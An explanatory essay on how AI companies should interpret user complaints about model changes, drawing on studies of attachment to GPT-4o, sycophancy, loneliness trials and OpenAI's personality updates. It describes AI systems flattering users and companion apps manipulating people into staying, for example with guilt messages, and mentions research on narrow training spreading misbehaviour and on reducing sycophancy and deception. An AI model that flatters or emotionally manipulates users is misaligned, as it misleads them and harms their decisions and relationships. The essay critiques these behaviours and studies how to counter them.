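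ChatGPT users are less attached on average than Replika users. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a later version of the research, which covered 54,861 posts from Replika and ChatGPT forums. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% after the Replika update and from 20% to 33% after the release of GPT-5. About 15% of the ChatGPT posts that expressed attachment-related loss also mentioned mental health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), a review, reports that Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below every human relationship.

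The Replika figure came from 101 volunteers on Replika forums, who were probably among the app's most devoted users, so a company shouldn't treat ordinary ChatGPT users who complain as if they had lost a partner. A few have lost something close to one, though. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) quotes a member of a Reddit companionship community who wrote, "I am grieving because they are nothing like themselves on GPT-5."

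### Whether heavy use harms people

A company would have more reason to discount a wish for the old model if talking to that model had made people worse off. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

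People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier and socialized less, even after the researchers accounted for how lonely and social they were at the start. They also scored higher on emotional dependence, which includes distress at being separated from the chatbot. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported this as the study's main finding, but it is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose marriage broke down in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

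The conditions the researchers did assign had small effects. For the same amount of time, people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. Personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. Even these comparisons aren't purely causal, because the researchers adjusted for time spent, which the assignment itself had affected. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Someone who types for six minutes may therefore be unusually keen to talk, while six minutes is typical for someone using the engaging voice, so matching them on time compares different kinds of people.

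There was no sign that the engaging voice produced more dependence than the neutral one. This is some evidence that a warm manner alone doesn't make people dependent, at least over a month of short conversations. But more than 70% of the participants had never used a companion chatbot, so few of them can have resembled the people who grieved for GPT-4o.

Participants were also slightly less lonely overall at the end of the month. The researchers could not attribute this to ChatGPT because everyone in the trial used it, so the cause might have been the season or a holiday.

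In a more recent experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group and spent more time with people. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they went back to using AI.

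This effect was causal but small, and participants knew they had given up AI, so they may have expected to feel better. It also had little to do with attachment. For 84% of participants, AI was most often a productivity tool, and some said they had asked other people for help instead when they went without it. A company that used this result to discount the wishes of people who confided in GPT-4o would also have to discount the wishes of people who used it for spreadsheets.

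### How many users are attached

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week, or about 1.2 million of 800 million, showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote detailed definitions to separate healthy use from worrying patterns, such as exclusive attachment at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. Mental health experts reviewed the definitions, and OpenAI used them to estimate how many real conversations showed these signs.

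OpenAI calls this an initial analysis and warns that the conversations are hard to detect because they are rare. Its system has to allow some false alarms to catch enough real cases. For example, if 0.1% of users are attached in this way, a system that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else will flag 0.15% of users, and almost half of those will be false alarms. OpenAI did not publish its error rates, so the true share could be well above or below 0.15%.

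The estimate leaves out people who were fond of GPT-4o but also had full lives. It also can't show how many of the people who complained were attached. If attached users were 100 times as likely as others to post about a change, they would make up about 13% of posters. To make up half, they would have to be more than 650 times as likely to post.

### How much such a preference should count

One argument for discounting these complaints is that users would, on reflection, reject the preference behind them. This is fairly convincing for flattery, because people seem to like it partly by mistake. If someone wants honest advice and chooses a flattering model because they think it is honest, a candid model gives them more of what they wanted. But Cheng and colleagues did not tell participants about the flattery and then ask them to choose again, so we don't know how many would have changed their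 minds. Caprini and colleagues' planned experiment, in which some people learn the right answer before rating the AI's reply, would be a better test.

The argument is much weaker for attachment. A member of the forum "My Boyfriend is AI" knows that her boyfriend is an AI, and she isn't missing any obvious fact that would change her mind. She might come to regret the relationship, but people regret human relationships too.

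The preference also can't be dismissed just because the product created it, since people get most of their tastes from what they happen to encounter. A love of opera is no less real because a neighbor played it every Sunday. How the product created the preference matters more. De Freitas describes an audit of five companion apps, all of which used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave. One message read, "I exist solely for you, remember?" In an experiment, such tactics kept people talking for longer. Someone who learned that a company had designed these messages to make them feel guilty would have good reason to distrust their own wish to stay.

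GPT-4o is a less clear case. OpenAI trained it partly on which answers users picked, and this rewards both flattery and usefulness. There is no evidence that anyone designed it to make people feel guilty about leaving. OpenAI could explain this training to users who miss the model and ask whether knowing about it changes what they want.

Defenders of the complaints can reply that adults may choose their own comforts, and some evidence supports them. In research that De Freitas reviews, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and 3% of Replika users in one study said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. The benefits may be limited, because in another study daily texts with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than daily texts with a chatbot. Kimberly Russell, a lawyer who works on harm from AI, told Axios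 that companion apps were isolating some adults from real support, though lawyers mostly see cases that have gone wrong.

The right to choose one's own comforts doesn't extend to comforts that harm other people. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, part of the harm from flattery fell on the person who never got an apology, and that person had not chosen the chatbot. That right also supports letting people choose a model or a setting, but it gives a company no reason to make flattery the default for hundreds of millions of people who never asked for it.

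Defenders also point out that grief is real whatever caused it, and the evidence supports them. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, found that users report grief comparable to losing a person. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) summarizes a study that found language about anxiety, stress, grief and suicide increased on Reddit after 30 disruptions to AI companions. Companies can reduce some of this pain by warning users. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes an experiment in which people felt less loss when they were warned before an AI interaction ended, and the warning helped strongly attached people most.

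Users' grief is a strong reason to withdraw a model carefully, but developers can learn little from it about how the next model should behave. Losing GPT-4o would have hurt users just as much if the model had been bad for them.

There is also good evidence that many complainants wanted creativity or reliability. In both of the larger collections of #keep4o posts, only a minority expressed attachment. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* describes Reddit users who posted GPT-4o's and GPT-5's replies together to show that GPT-4o's were better. They may have picked examples that favored GPT-4o, but a company can check such claims by running the same prompts many times, whether or not the person who posted them was attached to the model.

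That also answers part of the complaint that companies call their critics attached so they can ignore them. An attached user can still be right about a fault. Psychiatric labels also go beyond the research. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss*, a review of studies on the loss of AI companions, concludes that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on them as a clinical disorder.

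Experts also disagree about what is good for people in these conversations. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge models' replies to users in distress or with signs of emotional reliance, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. They still found 42% fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about emotional reliance. A company can't dismiss users by calling them attached, though the old behavior may still have been harmful even if users object to that label.

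One of OpenAI's examples shows how a user could experience an intended improvement as a loss. A user tells ChatGPT that they like talking to AI more than to real people. In the approved reply, ChatGPT thanks them and says it is there to add to the good things people give them, not replace them. Someone who was used to an affectionate answer might well call this cold. OpenAI could make the wording kinder, but it should keep the point about other people.

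### Telling attachment, warmth and flattery apart

A company can separate a taste for warmth from a taste for agreement by varying the two independently, as Cheng and colleagues did, but in real conversations over several weeks. Suppose users ask about plans that have a serious flaw, and rate the replies out of 10. Two groups of users might respond like this:

| Reply | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
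| Warm, points out the flaw | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Warm, approves the plan | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Plain, points out the flaw | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Plain, approves the plan | 6.3 | 7.4 |

Two groups of users might say they miss the old model's warmth, and both might like a warm, approving reply best. But group A would be almost as happy with a warm model that points out flaws, while group B cares little about tone and mostly wants approval. A company that tested only a warm, flattering model against a plain, candid one couldn't tell the groups apart. It would also need to test a warm, candid model and check that it really is candid, since training for warmth can make a model less likely to disagree.

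The company can then ask people to rate old advice again once they know how things turned out. For example, it could show someone the reply they got three months earlier when they asked whether to lend money to a cousin. If ratings of flattering replies fall from 7.8 to 6.5 while those of candid replies rise from 7.0 to 7.4, people prefer candor in hindsight. For ethical reasons, the company should not assign people flattering advice on serious decisions, but it could test minor decisions or use advice its models have already given.

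People can misjudge advice in hindsight too, because bad advice sometimes turns out well, and someone who never apologized can't see the friendship that an apology would have saved. So the company should also compare what happened to people who got each kind of advice, such as how many were on speaking terms with the other person again.

A quicker method is to ask what users would want for a friend. Someone who enjoys hearing that they were right may still see that a friend in the same quarrel needs to hear the other side. Suppose 60% of people choose the flattering reply for themselves, but only 25% choose it for a friend. Some of the people whose answers differ may be choosing comfort they wouldn't recommend, while others may be stricter with their friends than with themselves. The company should point out the difference to them and ask whether they want to change either answer. If most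 of them then choose the candid reply for themselves, that is much better evidence of a considered preference than the company's guess.

None of these tests detects a bond with one particular companion. To test for one, the company could offer to move the companion's name, saved memories and manner of speaking to the new model. The grieving user in *My Boyfriend is AI* said some people had managed to do this themselves. If a user is content after the move, they were attached to the persona, which the company can preserve without keeping the old model. If they still grieve, even though they can't tell the two models' replies apart in a blind test, no change to the new model's training is likely to give them what they want.

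## From evidence to a change in the model

In September 2026, some ChatGPT users complained that the chatbot was starting nearly every reply with their name. OpenAI told the model to use names less often. After GPT-6.2 came out in late November, users complained that the chatbot had stopped using their names. One user found that it used generic pet names even though it remembered the right nickname. *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee conceded the company had "overcorrected."

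The September complaints were good evidence that some users wanted their names used less often. They couldn't show how many users wanted this, or how much less often would be right, because users who liked an occasional "Hi, Maria" had no reason to post. OpenAI could have given random groups of users versions that used names in none, a tenth, a third or most of their replies, and asked each group whether that was too often or not often enough. OpenAI had also written the instruction for an earlier model, and GPT-6.2 may have followed it more strictly than that model did. After its problems with Claude Code, Anthropic added guidance to its CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that Claude Code reads, to ensure that changes meant for one model apply only to that model.

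### Comparing the methods

| | Complaint mining | A/B tests | Surveys of a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the company hears from | Users who feel strongly enough to write | Everyone in the test, though only some leave ratings | Anyone it picks who agrees to answer |
| What it measures | Reported faults and stated preferences | Clicks, use and retention, which may reflect revealed preferences | Stated preferences, or something closer to considered ones if people get time and information |
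| Speed | Hours | A week or two, or months for slow effects | Days or weeks |
| Main bias | Selection | Favors whatever pleases people quickly or keeps them talking | Wording, and wishes that cost nothing to express |
| Ease of manipulation | Easy for an organized group | Hard for outsiders, but a model can learn to win clicks | Hard for outsiders, but the company can slant the questions |
| Question it answers best | What might be wrong, and for whom? | What do people do differently with this version? | How many users want this? |

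Random selection is a strong defense against organized campaigns. Wu's collection of #keep4o posts came from 6,270 accounts, while ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Even if each account belonged to a different ChatGPT user, a random test group of 100,000 people would include fewer than one of these users on average, and a random survey of 1,000 people would have less than a 1% chance of including any.

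People who volunteer to test a model may not be representative of its users. In May 2025, OpenAI said it might add an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which interested users would try a model before launch and give feedback. If 2,000 people joined such a test and 300 of them were campaigning for an old model, the campaigners would make up 15% of the testers, whatever their share of all users. The company should still read their reports, because people who care that much may notice faults that others miss, but it shouldn't use their numbers to estimate how many users prefer the old model.

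None of the three methods can establish that the model itself changed, or that a trait people want is good for them. The company has to replay conversations to check whether the model changed. To judge whether a trait is good for people, it needs longer studies and a view of what the model is for, which its written principles supply.

### One complaint, step by step

Suppose a company with 50 million users replaces its chatbot's model. In the first week, 3,000 people post that "the new model is cold."

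The company first asks 200 of the users who complained for a reply that felt cold and for the reply they would have liked. Some are upset that the chatbot no longer mentions their children or their jobs. Others say its answers are curt or that it keeps finding fault with their plans. A few can't point to any particular reply. The company now has several explanations to test, but it doesn't know how common any of them is among its users.

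Next, the company replays saved conversations on the old and new models, with the users' permission. People who don't know which model wrote each reply check the replies for specific features. The company also runs the old model twice to see how much its replies vary between runs.

| What the replay shows | Likely explanation | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| The old model used saved details in 31% of replies, the new one in 4% | The software is failing to load memories | Repair it, then see whether the complaints stop |
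| The old model offered sympathy in 58% of replies to bad news, the new one in 22%; both point out flaws equally often | The tone has changed, but not the advice | Find out how many users want the old tone |
| Sympathy is unchanged, but the new model points out 70% of serious flaws instead of 40% | Users are experiencing candor as coldness | Keep the candor and try kinder wording |
| The replies differ no more than two runs of the old model do | People miss the old persona, or resent losing a choice | Offer an overlap period and help with moving the persona |

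Only the second result requires a survey at this stage. The company invites a random sample of users to compare warm and plain replies that point out the same flaws, without telling them which model wrote each reply. Of the 1,000 people who answer, 55% prefer the warm replies, 20% prefer the plain ones and 25% have no preference.

The company could keep the plain default and add a warmth setting, but this would help few people because most users leave defaults alone. If only 10% of those who dislike the default change it, 49.5% of all users will still get a style they like less. With a warm default and a plainness setting, the figure is 18%. If the survey had found that 12% preferred warmth and 30% preferred plainness, keeping the plain default and adding a warmth setting would have been the better choice.

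Before changing the default, the company has to build the warm model and check it. Rocher and colleagues found that training for warmth can make a model less accurate. If the first warm model points out only 55% of serious flaws, compared with 70% for the plain model, the company should try another way of adding warmth. If a later version matches the plain model, the company can give it to a random group of users for several months and look for effects on their decisions, relationships and dependence on the chatbot. If these look fine, it can change the default.

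The company should not follow this order when someone may be in danger. If a user reports that the new model told them to stop taking their medication, and the company can reproduce the reply, it should withdraw or restrict the model first and find out later how many people were affected.

### How much evidence each remedy needs

A company doesn't need the same confidence for every remedy. Let B be the benefit of a remedy if the company has understood the complaint correctly, C the damage if it has misunderstood, and p the probability that it is right. Acting is worthwhile on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means:

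p > C / (B + C)

Suppose an extra month's notice before retiring a model would do 10 units of good if many people depend on the model and waste 1 unit if they don't. The company should give the notice if there is at least about a 9% chance that many people depend on it. Now suppose a change to a reward signal would also do 10 units of good if the company is right, but 30 units of damage if it is wrong. The company should be at least 75% sure before making that change.

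The remedies in this table run roughly from those that need the least evidence to those that need the most.

| Remedy | What could go wrong | What should be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a fault | The repair breaks something else | One example that engineers can reproduce |
| Give notice, or keep the old version for a while | Extra cost; the old model's faults continue | Signs that some people depend on it |
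| Offer a setting | Some people choose an option that harms them | Evidence that tastes differ, and safety tests of each option |
| Change the default | Users who were happy and silent lose what they liked | A random sample, an A/B test and a check for slow effects |
| Change a reward signal | Training alters behavior that nobody meant to change | All of the above, plus broad tests of the retrained model |
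| Revise the written principles | Future models inherit the mistake | A case that the principles get wrong or don't cover, and wide consultation |

Faults are the easiest complaints to act on because hardly anyone wants to keep them. Google's chatbot, Gemini, kept insulting itself when it got stuck on a problem. "I am a fool," it wrote in one reply that Platformer quoted. Google didn't need a survey to know that this was wrong, and in August 2025 it said it was working on a fix.

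A company may not need a complaint to reverse a change to a model. In June 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to its o4-mini model after less than a week because its automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. The update was meant to improve the length of the model's answers.

Giving notice takes little effort, but keeping an old version indefinitely is harder to justify. TechRadar's *Time to cancel OpenAI sparks fresh fury by retiring GPT-4o model again* quotes a user who objected to losing GPT-4o "without even a fallback or opt-in legacy mode." Such a mode would have spared many people a loss, but it would also have kept them on a model that the Keemans found worse than GPT-5-mini at recognizing a crisis. That is a good reason to set an end date, though users would still have benefited from a long overlap between the old and new models.

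A company can usually reverse a system prompt default within hours. Changing a reward signal is riskier, because training can affect more than the behavior it targets. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Owain Evans, director of the research organization TruthfulAI, explained that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. His leading explanation is that the training sometimes changes how the model represents the character it is playing. If so, a model trained to praise people's poems might also start to approve of their investments.

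The effects of training can also spread too little. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly," and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. A company that trained its model to respond more kindly to bereaved users might find the model just as curt as before with users who had failed an exam. Some people who had complained would notice no improvement, and the company might wrongly conclude that nothing would satisfy them.

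More encouraging evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten known problems, including sycophancy and deception. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. They also worked on a test that the agents had not trained for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

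These results probably apply better to flattery than to coldness. All ten problems had public tests, so the agents could measure their progress. Coldness has no standard test, and Willison admitted that he wouldn't know how to test for the "emotional nuance" that one GPT-4o user missed. A company should write its own test before training, covering situations and languages that the training leaves out. The fix has failed for most users if the model becomes kinder only in the situations it trained on. The test should also check whether the model has begun to agree with users more, which would be an unwanted side effect.

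### What OpenAI did after the GPT-4o protests

After an April 2025 update did well in its A/B test but turned out to flatter users, OpenAI promised to block launches over issues such as personality or deception, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI announces its updates, but they can't easily check whether it keeps the first promise because they rarely hear about blocked launches.

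Three months later, OpenAI removed GPT-4o without warning. Altman told reporters at a dinner, described in Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, that the company had assumed almost everyone would be happy with an upgrade. He said that only "a very small percentage" of people had parasocial relationships (one-sided emotional bonds) with the models. He also said that revenue from OpenAI's API had roughly doubled in the 48 hours after GPT-5's launch. That increase reflects demand from developers, who pay for the API, but it doesn't show whether people who chatted with GPT-4o liked its replacement.

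Besides restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer. It announced the change on 15 August, eight days after the launch, and said users had found the model too formal. In the announcement, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, OpenAI said that GPT-5 would add touches such as "Good question" and "Great start," and that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objected that OpenAI hadn't explained how praising people's messages differs from flattering them.

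The company could test whether the model's praise means anything by giving it 100 thoughtful questions and 100 careless ones. If it calls questions in both sets "good" equally often, the praise is empty. OpenAI's announcement included no figures and compared the new personality only with the previous version of GPT-5. At least one user saw the change as a loss. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer who was about to release a product built on GPT-5 complained that "Great question!" had started appearing in its responses.

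Eight days was also too short to study any lasting effect on users. When OpenAI updated the model that October, it created new tests for replies that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence and used them to compare the new version with the 15 August one, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card*. It would have been better to run such tests before making the model warmer.

OpenAI has kept adjusting the default. In 2026, it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational on 22 January and "more measured and grounded in tone" on 10 February. On 3 March, it released GPT-5.3 Instant, which used fewer caveats and, according to its release notes, "directly reflects user feedback." Later that month, OpenAI cut back on teasers such as "You'll never believe…" at the end of replies. According to *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to* (Gangwar, 2026), it made GPT-5.5 Instant more natural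 in conversation in May and "more fun to talk to" in June.

OpenAI thus changed the model's style six times in about five months. Each change may have been an improvement. Cutting the teasers probably was, and a company that looked only at how long people kept talking might have left them in. But January's change lasted only 19 days before the next change, too short a time to learn whether users had got used to it. Such frequent changes would also make it hard for OpenAI to tell which one a complaint was about.

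When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement in January 2026, users protested again. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that during a live podcast with Altman on 6 February, the host said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were coming in. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. In another forum thread, *Please don't retire GPT-5.1 Thinking*, users tried to save that newer model by collecting examples of what GPT-5.2 did worse. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March anyway.

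OpenAI had reasonable grounds for treating the two GPT-4o protests differently. In August, it had little idea how many people depended on the model, but restoring it took little effort and was easy to reverse, so weak evidence was enough to justify doing so. By February, it had six months of usage figures, though these were less informative than they seemed, and it could point to newer models with adjustable warmth. The notice period is harder to defend. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users 15 days and o3's users 90, although some GPT-4o users had already shown how badly they would take the loss.

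Anthropic's clearest response to user feedback in 2026 was to restore high reasoning effort as Claude Code's default. The evidence about what users preferred was mixed, but anyone who wanted faster answers could still choose medium effort. After the investigation, Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits and opened an account on X to explain its product decisions. The reset compensated people whose limits had run out too fast, and also benefited many who had lost nothing.

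### Letting users choose

Four days after OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer, it would have been too soon to expect everyone to agree on the change, and Altman had already offered a different solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reported that users would soon be able to adjust the style themselves. Settings suit a product whose users want very different things, and they make it less important to find the perfect default.

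The people most vulnerable to flattery may also be the most likely to choose it. Altman wrote in August 2025 that most users can keep a clear line between reality and fiction, "but a small percentage cannot." Suppose 1% of users are vulnerable in this way, and 60% of them choose a flattering personality when a company offers one, compared with 10% of everyone else. Vulnerable people would then make up 5.7% of those who use the flattering personality, nearly six times their share of all users. Offering flattery as an option is still better than making it the default, which would expose nearly all vulnerable users, but it is worse than not offering it.

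Even settings for harmless traits can have this effect over time. In *GPT-5.1 follows custom instructions and glazes*, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's product chief warned about customization, which can create feedback loops. A lonely user might turn up the chatbot's warmth, grow more attached to it, and then want it even warmer.

A company can reduce the risk by offering control over tone but not over honesty. It also has to test the settings in combination. If users can set warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use to three levels each, there are 27 combinations for every base personality. A model might stay candid when either warmth or enthusiasm is turned up, but stop mentioning flaws when both are. The company should check the combinations people actually choose and look for harm among those people.

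### Relying on written principles

Written principles help a company refuse a popular request. When users ask for uncritical praise, the company can point to a rule against flattery that it published before the dispute. Outsiders can also cite that rule to criticize the company when its model flatters people.

The rule won't settle every case, because someone still has to decide whether "Great start" is encouragement or flattery. A company can also rewrite its principles. OpenAI updated its Model Spec in September, October and December 2025. The October update added the section on emotional reliance, a sensible response to a problem that had become much more visible that year. A company under commercial pressure could loosen a rule just as quickly, although publishing every change, as OpenAI does in a public changelog, would make this harder to hide.

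It is also unclear why a company's staff should decide how a chatbot treats hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes a team that works on the "ideal persona" for Claude. *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026) profiles the ethicists who shape Claude's constitution, an 84-page document meant to give the model good judgment and an ethical character. These people may know far more about the subject than the average user, but users didn't choose them and can't replace them.

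OpenAI has consulted the public to some extent. Its September 2025 update drew on its survey about contested prompts, though OpenAI made the final decisions. A company could go further by paying a random group of users to read the principles, hear from people who disagree about them and propose changes, and then publishing its reasons for rejecting any proposal. The group's conclusions would reflect considered preferences better than a hashtag or a quick survey. A panel of users would still leave out people who never use the chatbot but are affected by its advice, such as the other person in a user's quarrel, so the company should invite some of them too.

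### Responding to protests

If a company restores a model whenever enough people protest, it gives users a reason to organize. Users with large followings and free time will get their way more often than those who stop using the product. People who prefer the new model have no obvious reason to start a campaign, so the company would hear only from those who want the old one back.

But a company that ignores protests will miss early warnings. On 2 August 2025, about 200 people held a funeral in a San Francisco warehouse for Claude 3, whose models Anthropic had recently shut down. One mourner said in a eulogy that listening to Claude 3 Sonnet might have shaped everything about them. Platformer admitted that it had been easy to dismiss many of the mourners as eccentrics. Five days later, OpenAI removed GPT-4o and faced a similar but much larger reaction. OpenAI couldn't have learned from the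 funeral how many of its users were attached to GPT-4o, but the funeral was a good reason to find out before removing it.

A company can treat the content of a complaint separately from the number of people who repeat it. It would investigate every new and specific report, even if only one person made it, and use random samples to estimate how many people agree, so that copies of the same post would add no influence.

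The dispute over names is a small example of how this can work. The OpenAI employee who announced the fix thanked one user, who had reported that ChatGPT didn't use their name in six different conversations. That report got a result that thousands of messages about GPT-4o had not, partly because the request was much easier to grant, but also because OpenAI could check the report.
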